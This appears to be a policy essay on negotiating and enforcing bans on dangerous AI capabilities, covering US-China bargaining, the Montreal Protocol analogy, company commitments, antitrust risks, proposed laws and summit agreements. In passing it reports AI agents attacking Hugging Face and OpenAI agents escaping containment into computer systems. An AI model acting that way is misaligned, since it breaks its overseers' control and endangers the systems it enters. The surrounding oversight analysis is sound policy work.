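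A ban on a capability that nobody has yet favours the follower, because it limits how far the leader can advance while the follower catches up. This may be especially true of a ban on self-improving AI. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China. He argues that this advantage will increasingly become an advantage in speed, because more computing power can run more automated researchers. A ban on automated AI research would prevent the United States from using its chips for the purpose from which it expects to gain the most.

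A strict limit on training could have a similar effect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes to ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the compute used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Its drafters concede that the United States would give up its technological lead, but think that racing would be worse.

### What the two governments want

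American leaders have mostly asked for terms that preserve their lead over China. President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Amodei disagrees with Trump about slowing down, but he also wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he promises that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. That promise fits the slowdown in the table much better than the ceiling. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them.

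Chinese officials reject that aim. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson answered Amodei's essay by calling on all parties to work together and warning against "confrontation and vicious competition". The Commerce Ministry accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. These answers leave open which rule Beijing would accept, but it has little reason to sign one that keeps its developers permanently behind. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said at a panel discussion that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A follower that believes this has another reason to hold out, because it will expect better terms later.

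Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favours extending the American lead, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. In Fearon's model, a larger lead could bring the United States better terms but also a longer wait for an agreement. If the lead reduced what the United States lost while it waited from 5 units a year to 2, the average wait in the example above would rise from one year to about 1.4 years. If the lead also increased China's yearly loss by 3 units, the average wait would stay at one year.

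Supporters of a race often assume that any slowdown would quickly cost the United States its lead. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued that every month counted because the country was "only six to nine months ahead". ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this assumption. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American developers so closely. Chinese developers learn from American models' answers, methods others have already shown to work, and published research. ChinaTalk compares this to drafting, in which a cyclist saves effort by riding close behind another.

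If the leader slows down, a follower that relies on the leader may slow down too. Reducing its computing power also sets the leader back less than it seems to, because each step in capability needs several times as much compute as the last. If a step takes ten times as much, a developer that gives up half its chips falls back by only about 0.3 of a step. ChinaTalk expects limits on compute or on automated research to shrink the United States' lead, but probably not eliminate it.

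Parrack also thinks the United States has room to slow down. He considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies could not. If four American companies shared nine units of computing power equally, each would have 2.25 units against one for a combined Chinese project, a much smaller advantage than nine to one. 80,000 Hours puts the total American advantage at 16 to one, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

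These arguments make it easier for Washington to hold back on its own, but they may make a shared rule less attractive to Beijing. ChinaTalk argues that longer delays before American companies release new models would probably preserve the American lead and might even widen it, because Chinese developers would have less to learn from. Meanwhile, the American companies would keep improving their models in private. Even if Washington presented the delay as a safety measure, Beijing could see it as a way to stay ahead.

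### Paying a follower to join

A leader can offer a follower a side payment to accept terms that leave it behind. The payment has to make the follower want to join, and preferably also less willing to cheat later. Whether it discourages cheating depends on what happens to the payment after a breach.

The follower in this example gets only 2 units per period from restraint. It can get 5 by racing alone until the leader finds out, and then 1 while both race. Suppose the leader offers it something worth 1 unit per period. The table shows how much the follower must value a payoff at the time of discovery, relative to the same payoff today, to keep the ban.

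| Side payment | Minimum value of the later payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Stops when the leader discovers a breach | 60% |
| The follower keeps it after a breach | 75% |
| The follower keeps it, and it is worth 2 while racing alone | 80% |

A payment that the follower can keep even if it breaks the ban makes the ban more attractive to sign but gives the follower no extra reason to comply. If the payment also helps the follower cheat, the ban is less stable than it would be without the payment.

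The leader can cut off access to its safe models immediately after a breach, because it runs them on its own computers. But access may be worth little to China, whose own models often cost less and are, by some measures, just as capable. Access also enables distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, so a follower could keep part of the benefit after access ends. In September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models. The Chinese Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and the practice common.

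Relief from export controls is more valuable to a country short of chips, but chips are also what a country would most need to break the ban secretly. Renting out access to chips is safer than selling them because access can be cut off, which also makes it more useful for punishing violations. Beijing may not find even chips attractive while it is trying to do without American ones. Amodei wants to tighten the controls while pursuing a joint slowdown in AI, which raises a different problem. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to chips.

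The follower could also compensate the leader. Under a ceiling, the United States would gradually lose its lead, and China could offer secure supplies of rare earths in return. The two countries already have a similar arrangement, in which Beijing promised to keep rare earths flowing in exchange for lower tariffs. Because China can stop supplies after an American breach, they would reward the United States for complying as well as for signing.

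If Chinese and American scientists working together find a better way to detect a breach or stop a model from escaping, both countries become safer, and neither loses by sharing the result. But neither can take the knowledge back if the other cheats, so sharing it does little to deter cheating. Some safety research can also speed up AI development, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is more useful. The two sides would probably find it easiest to start with inspection methods and the security of model weights.

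Some payments are too dangerous for a leader to make, even when they would secure an agreement. Fearon distinguishes ordinary bargaining over shares from the relative-gains problem, in which a state rejects a profitable deal because its rival might use what it gains to make threats later and cannot credibly promise not to. Fearon found little evidence that this fear had prevented agreements in trade talks between the United States and Europe.

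People who influence AI policy openly express the fear of falling behind. Amodei suggests in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a country three years behind in AI could be like a medieval army facing marines from the Second World War. A leader that believes this will not want to offer a rival chipmaking machines in return for joining a ban, because the machines would still be useful years after the ban collapsed. Medical services that depend on the leader's models would give the rival much less lasting power. Even a generous supply of chips to a small country with no frontier developer would create little danger if inspectors could watch the data centre.

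### Outsiders and models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. 80,000 Hours puts the best Chinese models, most of which are open-weight, about six and a half months behind American ones. Both estimates depend on the tests used, and a follower can match a leader on popular tests but still be weaker at other work.

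If the leaders stop and open-weight developers four months behind them continue at the same pace, the public gets a forbidden capability at the same time as it would have without a ban. Suppose the leaders are 12 months from the capability and open-weight developers are 16 months from it. If the leaders stop, nobody has the capability until month 16 instead of month 12, but the public gets it in month 16 either way.

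Restraint by the leaders delays public access only if outsiders were relying on them. By ChinaTalk's estimates, Chinese developers gain about seven months of progress by following American ones closely. If open-weight developers depended on the leaders as much and lost all that help, the public would get the capability around month 23. The delay would probably be shorter, because outsiders could still learn from what the leaders released before stopping, and perhaps from one another.

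The effect of distillation depends on what the ban forbids. If a leader builds a dangerous model and sells access to it, others can copy some of its abilities by distilling it, without stealing its weights. If the leader keeps the model inside the company, others cannot distil it, though spies could still steal the weights. If nobody builds the model, there is nothing to copy or steal. Amodei has backed measures against both theft and unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Such measures would slow outsiders even without a ban, but China would see them as another attempt to hold it back.

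The outcome depends most on whether China is an outsider. The draft treaty on superintelligence estimates that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up. A ban that included Chinese companies would also stop many of the strongest open-weight models at their source. But one new outsider could undo the ban by releasing an open-weight model, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded copies.

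The draft is therefore intended for almost every country to join. It would use access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as an incentive, and sanctions if that failed. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many universities and ordinary companies as well as frontier developers.

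In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes starting with a coalition of democracies that would share chips and the benefits of AI among its members and deny chips to adversaries. More countries would join as membership became more attractive. This could win over states that have no frontier developer and mainly want access to the technology. But members would also have to reject AI-powered repression, a condition the Chinese government would be unlikely to accept. The coalition might therefore attract many outsiders but not China, whose membership matters most for a ban.

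### The Montreal Protocol as a test

The Montreal Protocol faced a similar problem, because countries that kept making CFCs could have taken over the markets of those that stopped. Every UN member state eventually joined. Trade restrictions, money for poorer members and affordable substitutes all helped persuade them.

From 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol stopped importing CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they also stopped exporting CFCs to them. They restricted imports of some goods containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed outside would therefore lose suppliers and customers as more countries joined. The treaty allowed exceptions for non-members that could show they were following its rules, so a country could avoid the restrictions without joining.

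AI chips are the closest counterpart to the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, because the few governments that control their supply could reserve them for members of a ban. Current American chip controls differ in that they target China whatever its developers do. To use chips as the protocol used trade, the United States would have to offer them to any country that complied, including China. Trade restrictions would also miss open-weight models, which people can download from other countries. Members could stop their own cloud companies from running a banned model, but they couldn't stop everyone who has a few chips from running it.

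The Montreal Protocol also had more time to work. CFCs damage the ozone layer roughly in proportion to how much people release, so a country that joined late, as India did in 1992, reduced the benefit without destroying it. A ban on a dangerous AI capability would not have several years to bring in a country that could build and release the forbidden model.

Poorer members had ten extra years to comply and, from 1991, could get help from the Multilateral Fund, which richer members paid for. The fund started with $160 million for three years and could grow by up to $80 million if China and India joined. It covered the agreed extra costs of complying, such as converting a refrigerator factory.

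A similar fund could give countries without frontier developers access to computing power and safe models. Using one for China would be much harder. Officials can estimate the cost of converting a factory, but nobody knows what a government would lose by giving up self-improving AI, and both sides would have reasons to exaggerate. American politicians would also be reluctant to finance their country's main rival. China would be more likely to receive concessions in a direct bargain than grants from a fund.

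AI has no close counterpart to the substitutes for CFCs. A chemical company that developed a good alternative coolant could sell it to the same customers and profit from the ban. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would phase them out. Some electronics companies saved money by cleaning circuit boards without them. The ban cost these companies less than they had feared.

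Developers could get some of the expected benefits of self-improving AI from narrower systems, such as ones that design drugs but cannot do AI research. They could also keep using AI under human direction. But no known substitute offers the same speed, which is what a country trying to win a race wants most. Substitutes are more promising for other forbidden capabilities. A model that helps doctors but contains little information about making pathogens more dangerous might satisfy most medical customers, and a country that could get one cheaply would have less reason to stay outside a ban.

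## Agreements among competing companies

Developers could ban a capability among themselves without waiting for their governments to negotiate a treaty. Few companies work at the frontier, and their engineers understand the dangers better than most officials do. These companies have made joint safety promises since 2023, and in September 2026 the heads of four rival companies publicly endorsed a slower pace, but none has agreed to forgo a capability.

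### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

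This promise covers development as well as release, and it applies regardless of what rivals do. But each company chooses its own thresholds, decides whether a model has reached them and judges its own safeguards. A company with very high thresholds could keep the promise without changing its plans.

In 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks. It recognised none from the other eight of the 20 signatories, including Zhipu. xAI had only a draft by the deadline, then missed its own date for the final version by three months. The review of 12 frameworks mentioned earlier found that most lacked a clear, binding commitment to halt development, although that was the strongest promise the companies had made in Seoul.

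Breaches have led to criticism but no penalties. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published safety information about it only weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them, and no body exists to settle such a dispute.

Companies can also weaken the commitments by rewriting their own policies. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and now promises delays that depend partly on its competitors, an exception not in the Seoul text. The other signatories could object only in public.

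### From an employees' letter to a White House accord

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and called on the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). They were describing something like the prisoner's dilemma and asking the government to change the payoffs. The letter did not bind them or their employers.

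On 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside experts, called embedded evaluators, the same kind of access as employees so that they could check whether it followed its own safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek similar coordination with authoritarian states. Amodei worried that AI was speeding up its own development, and that a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could cause catastrophic damage.

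His rivals replied within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), as saying "Dario is right." Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was correct but the details needed work.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI soon did the same. Musk and Hassabis endorsed a direction without promising anything specific. None of the four said how much development should slow or for how long, but Amodei thinks American companies should not slow down by more than their lead over China. If that lead is six to seven months, as ChinaTalk estimates, they could delay by about half a year in total unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

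The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI accepted internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and President Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported.

On 3 December the companies and the administration set deadlines. CNA (2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review its compliance.

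These dates make the accord easier to check than the replies to Amodei's essay, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. But the controls concern supervision and are meant to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's agents did in July. A company could therefore meet every deadline and still build self-improving AI.

The White House announced no penalty for missing a date. If a company falsely claimed to have met one, the Federal Trade Commission might take action against it for deceiving consumers, and investors might sue if it misled them. A company that openly missed a date would mainly risk embarrassment and the administration's displeasure. That displeasure could matter to companies that depend on federal contracts and export licences, depending on how much the president cares about the accord.

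### The antitrust problem

American competition law makes it risky for rivals to go much further on their own. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If two car makers agree to delay their new models, customers wait longer and neither company fears losing them to the other. An agreement to delay AI models could have the same effect, even if the motive is safety.

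Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, without considering the reasons for them. Agreements to limit output often fall into this group. Courts judge other agreements by a "rule of reason", which weighs their harm to competition against their benefits to it. Safety is hard to weigh in this test because it is not itself an effect on competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a rule that barred members of an American engineers' society from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Companies that agreed to slow down AI development because competition makes it reckless would make a similar argument.

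Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September. According to Huamani, they want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, largely through Amodei's essay and the replies to it on 12 September, and that this reduces the value of their subscriptions. They also cite the July letter as an early sign of coordination. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

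Successful plaintiffs in such cases can recover three times their loss. If ten million subscribers had each lost $20, the companies would owe $600 million.

The companies could argue in their defence, among other things, that there was no agreement, since the executives may simply have shared an opinion. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that plaintiffs need more than similar behaviour by competitors to bring such a case. The subscribers can answer that Amodei invited rivals to cooperate. According to The Indian Express, he wrote that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" while laws were slow to pass. But the subscribers would still have to show that the rivals accepted and that customers lost something as a result.

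The companies could also rely on their right to petition the government, which generally protects competitors who jointly ask for a law. That should cover most of the July letter, but not a private agreement to slow down until the law passed. If the court applied the rule of reason, they could argue that common safety tests help customers compare and trust products. This argument defends shared tests better than it defends an agreed delay.

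Denying that there was an agreement is the easiest of these defences, but it becomes weaker as the agreement becomes more useful. A statement such as "We should pace the frontier" commits nobody and is hard to prosecute. A signed promise not to train a certain kind of model, with inspections and a $10 billion bond, would be a much more effective ban, but it would also give plaintiffs much stronger evidence of an agreement.

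In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme for pausing after a failed test. Each developer could decide for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. Developers could agree in advance to pause together. They could have one auditor test all their models, and all of them would pause if any model failed. Or the law could require the tests and the pause. Voluntary pauses carry the least legal risk but are the easiest to abandon, while a law could bind developers without any agreement between them.

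Embedded evaluators could create a similar risk if they worked at several companies. An evaluator may tell the public whether Anthropic kept its promise. But if the evaluator told OpenAI when Anthropic planned to train its next model, and the two companies adjusted their schedules, a court might conclude that they had reached an illegal agreement through the evaluator. The evaluators would need rules that let them report breaches without passing on business plans.

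### What government permission would change

Amodei suggested in September that the government mediate between the companies or issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI could begin without waiting for an antitrust exemption or legislation. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies, because they could use the exemption to stifle competition.

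The protection a waiver gives depends on who grants it. The Justice Department can tell companies in a letter that it does not intend to sue over a proposed agreement, but private plaintiffs and state governments could still sue. Encouragement from officials offers little protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support prices, although they argued that federal officials had known of the programme and approved it. The White House accord alone would therefore probably not protect companies that used its meetings to agree on a delay.

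Congress could grant a real antitrust exemption, as it already has for national defence. The Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies in response to a threat to national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims if they follow the approved plan. The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate suppliers of medical equipment. An administration that regarded self-improving AI as a threat to national defence could try to use the same power for a pause. The Trump administration seems unlikely to do so, because it wants American companies to outpace Chinese ones.

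A law that directly required all developers to observe the same limit would avoid most of the problem, because companies would be obeying the law and would not need promises from their rivals.

### The two proposals of 30 November

On 30 November, Amodei outlined such a law. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common limits. The table compares the proposals as reported in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa* and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

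| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Federal law for frontier companies | Common standards for the industry |
| Limit on capability | No training or deployment above set thresholds without matching safety | No progress past set thresholds without adequate safeguards, and a limit on how far AI may surpass people |
| Limit on speed | 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build the next | None stated |
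| Who sets the thresholds | A qualified government agency | Not stated |
| Who checks | Government or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | Not stated |
| What follows a breach | Authorities could block release, training or internal use | Not stated |

The proposals are more alike than their reception suggested. Both amount to a conditional capability ban, because they would let developers reach a dangerous capability once they had good enough safeguards. Neither gives numerical thresholds. Altman called his proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

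They differ most over enforcement. In June, Amodei asked for government power to block the deployment of a model that posed unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research. His November proposal would extend that power to training and internal use. This matters a lot for a ban on self-improving AI, because a company could use a model to design its successors without releasing it.

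A government could also abuse this power by blocking the model of a company it disliked and approving a similar one from a political ally. Amodei's June proposal therefore limited the power to the four named risks and called for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. thezvi raises the opposite worry, that tests and audits may have no consequences. The major developers already test their models before release, so a law requiring tests would change little unless it also blocked the release of models that failed.

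Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. They propose perplexity as part of the measure of progress, which has the weaknesses already described. They also complain that OpenAI has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Common limits would solve that problem only if somebody checked that companies followed them. OpenAI does not oppose legislation, and Altman had welcomed a federal safety framework in September. But if the companies adopted common limits by private agreement, they would be doing roughly what the subscribers accuse them of.

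### How much would a waiting period slow AI?

Amodei's waiting period is the most specific of these ideas, and it would slow progress more when new models come faster. Suppose each new model greatly helps to build the next, and a generation takes 120 days. If the developer has to wait 60 days before using each new model this way, the cycle takes up to 180 days and progress slows by as much as a third. If automation shortened the work to 30 days, the same wait would lengthen the cycle to 90 days and slow progress by two thirds.

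The rule therefore has the most effect when AI research speeds up. However fast the work became, a 60-day wait would allow at most about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four. Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow 26, so it would barely limit a fast takeoff. According to UA.News, Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor, and suggests that it may become longer than 14 days.

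A developer could get around the limit in at least two ways. The proposed law would apply only to a model much more capable than its predecessors, so a company might release a series of small improvements, none large enough to trigger the law. It could also label capability research as safety work, which the rule exempts. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that under Anthropic's present rule, the company itself decides which research counts as safety work. To prevent both, an agency would have to measure improvements against a fixed earlier model and let evaluators inspect the exempted work.

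### The companies' own pauses

Both companies have also slowed some work independently, which the antitrust plaintiffs accept is legal. Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had effectively dared them to do so in September, writing that otherwise people would know their appeals were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt.

Anthropic says it is delaying its next model by at least six weeks to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. No incident caused the delay, and the company may extend it in January if the improvements are insufficient. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow, and that the most sensitive models must now run on computers with tightly restricted access. Anthropic says it has also fixed more than 18,000 internal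 security problems. Smaller research projects continue and will make up for some of the lost time.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost". The pause followed failures to contain its own agents, so the company might have needed much of that time for repairs anyway. The pause is therefore weaker evidence of voluntary restraint than a delay without an incident would be, but it is still evidence that a leading developer can stop.

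Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can learn much from Anthropic's delay either. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see training begin. Anthropic had already told investors in its 26 October share prospectus that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month, and it released two new models on 9 November. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the day of Amodei's essay, although index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason.

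Anthropic could face legal claims for lying to investors in its prospectus, so it probably did postpone something. But investors couldn't bring such claims just because the company decided to end the delay. Since its shares began trading on 19 November, Anthropic has also had to answer to shareholders who may dislike long pauses.

Embedded evaluators could settle some of these doubts by checking the training schedule, when a run started and how researchers used a new model during the 14 days. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, but thezvi reports that they do not receive the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

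Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but the evaluators have less power. A bank cannot remove its supervisors, and their agency can order it to change its practices. AI evaluators are there at the company's invitation. If they found a breach, they could report it within the limits the company had agreed to, but they could not stop the training run. Amodei's proposed law would make their presence compulsory and leave the power to stop a run with the authorities.

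### Who benefits from the rules?

In 2025, Sacks had made the broader accusation that Anthropic was using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to hold back its competitors. The economic case for this suspicion rests on fixed costs. Audits and security costing $50 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company earning $50 billion, but 10 per cent at one earning $500 million. The larger company might gain more from having fewer competitors than it spent on compliance.

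Amodei responds that the law should apply only to frontier companies. The economist Alex Tabarrok, cited by UA.News, argues that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas the debate over AI rules is public and many people distrust the industry. Anthropic has also asked for some rules that would burden it. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they followed the regulations.

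The objection still has some force. An exemption helps a new company only until it reaches the frontier, which is when it starts to threaten the leaders. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked, and one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. The promise suggests the draft did not match what Amodei now says he wants.

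Exempting small companies also creates a gap in a capability ban. As algorithms improve, a company with modest revenue may be able to build what only the largest companies could build before. A law could exempt small companies from costly paperwork while still forbidding them to build the dangerous capability.

Some advantage to the leading companies may help a ban. Companies that profit from a rule have a reason to follow it and report violators. DuPont, for example, could profit from replacing CFCs. But the same profit gives customers and regulators a reason to suspect the rule. An independent agency that set the thresholds could reduce that suspicion better than the companies' own assurances.

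### What the law already requires

Some laws on frontier developers are already in force, and others soon will be. The table shows three of them.

| Law | Main duties | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation |
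| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315. Amodei groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents. He supported all three laws but argued in June that transparency was no longer enough to address the risks.

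None of these laws forbids a capability. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 came closer. It would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though they could still have built and tested it. Amendments negotiated with the governor removed that provision.

The European Commission has stronger powers under the EU AI Act. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models, and it can require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers depend on the risks a model poses and on whether its provider has met its duties, so a developer may offer a very capable model if it manages the risks adequately. The bans in Article 5 of the Act apply to uses of AI, not capabilities.

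The fines also differ greatly in their power to deter. For a company with annual revenue of $60 billion, 3 per cent is $1.8 billion, 600 times the highest fine in New York. Neither fine would be enough to deter a company that stood to gain $20 billion by breaking a rule, as in the earlier example of a bond. An order to withdraw the model could cost the company much more than the fine.

California's law lets companies make their own promises enforceable. The state can fine a large developer that fails to follow its published framework, so a developer that included a promise not to build self-improving AI would have a legal duty to keep it. This would also avoid the antitrust problem, because each company could act alone. But the company could later remove the promise, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

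So far, companies have little reason to make their most ambitious promises enforceable by the state. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for the California law separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and regards the policy as the real one and the framework as a submission for the law. A legislature could change this by requiring companies to use a single framework for both purposes and to give longer notice before weakening it. Some companies might then promise less, but the public would know which promises they were willing to be fined for breaking.

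## What rival states have agreed and what has been drafted

American state laws cannot stop a Chinese developer from building self-improving AI. That would take an agreement between the American and Chinese governments. By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed in writing to hold talks about AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. American officials had described two other agreements in press briefings and interviews, but none of these agreements bans an AI capability.

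### The Washington summit of September 2026

After President Xi's three-day visit to Washington in late September, each government published its own summary. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, due to meet next by November, and a communication channel for incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry listed the same dialogue and channel in an eight-point consensus.

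The two summaries use different names for the technology. The White House wrote that both sides had agreed on the term "super intelligence", which President Trump prefers. The Chinese ministry wrote only that it respected the American wording, and kept using "artificial intelligence". Trump uses his term for all AI, whereas researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems vastly better than people. If a later agreement set a joint rule on "super intelligence", the rule might therefore be read as covering all AI, including current chatbots, or only systems that don't exist yet.

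Trump also told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", because it led China by at least a year and China wanted to stop American progress. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he added that a country in the lead does not "open it up". Inspections would require the United States to do so. Trump's estimate of the lead is also about twice ChinaTalk's six to seven months, and the larger he thinks the lead is, the more he will expect to lose from a ban.

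### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip restrictions. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi were going to do "some joint guardrails" because the technology might be "too super". This was a new position for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

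Treasury Secretary Bessent described a more specific agreement on CNBC the same day, but he worded it in three ways. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. An air-defence system that shoots down a drone without human involvement would break the first rule but probably not the other two. A general could satisfy the third by ordering an attack and leaving every later decision to the software. TechRadar points out that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

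Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to a report by China's state news agency Xinhua quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This account is broader than Bessent's because it would include civilian systems, which he did not mention. But it is also weaker, because Xinhua reported what Xi proposed, while Bessent reported what both leaders had agreed. The two accounts are compatible, but the Chinese one does not confirm that Xi accepted a rule about military operations.

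### The nuclear statement of 2024

An earlier agreement is better documented. When President Biden met Xi in Lima in November 2024, both governments recorded in their summaries that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This line is narrower than Bessent's and easier to understand, since it's clear what counts as a nuclear weapon. It still allows software to warn of an attack and recommend a response, which a president might have only minutes to question.

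The nuclear statement is also shallow in the sense used by Downs and colleagues. The United States had already adopted the same policy in 2022, and few leaders would want to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The two sides cannot check each other's command systems, but they have little reason to cheat.

The table applies the main tests of a binding agreement to all four items.

| | Evidence for it | Defined line | Verification | Penalty for a breach | Reason to comply |
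|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | Both governments' summaries | Fairly clear | None | None | Strong, because it costs little |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments' summaries | No agreed triggers | None | None | Moderate, because each side wants warnings |
| Human involvement in major military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent's account | Key words undefined | None | None | Weaker where software reacts faster than people |
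| Joint guardrails, November 2026 | Trump's announcement | None yet | None | None | Depends on the terms |

The first three concern communication or the use of AI. Both governments could keep all three while their developers built self-improving AI. The guardrails might eventually include a capability ban, but Trump's remarks in September make that unlikely under his presidency unless his view of the danger changes.

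### What an incident channel can do

Even without a ban, an incident channel can stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963. During the Six-Day War of 1967, Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty by mistake, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards the ship. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why the aircraft were flying, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war.

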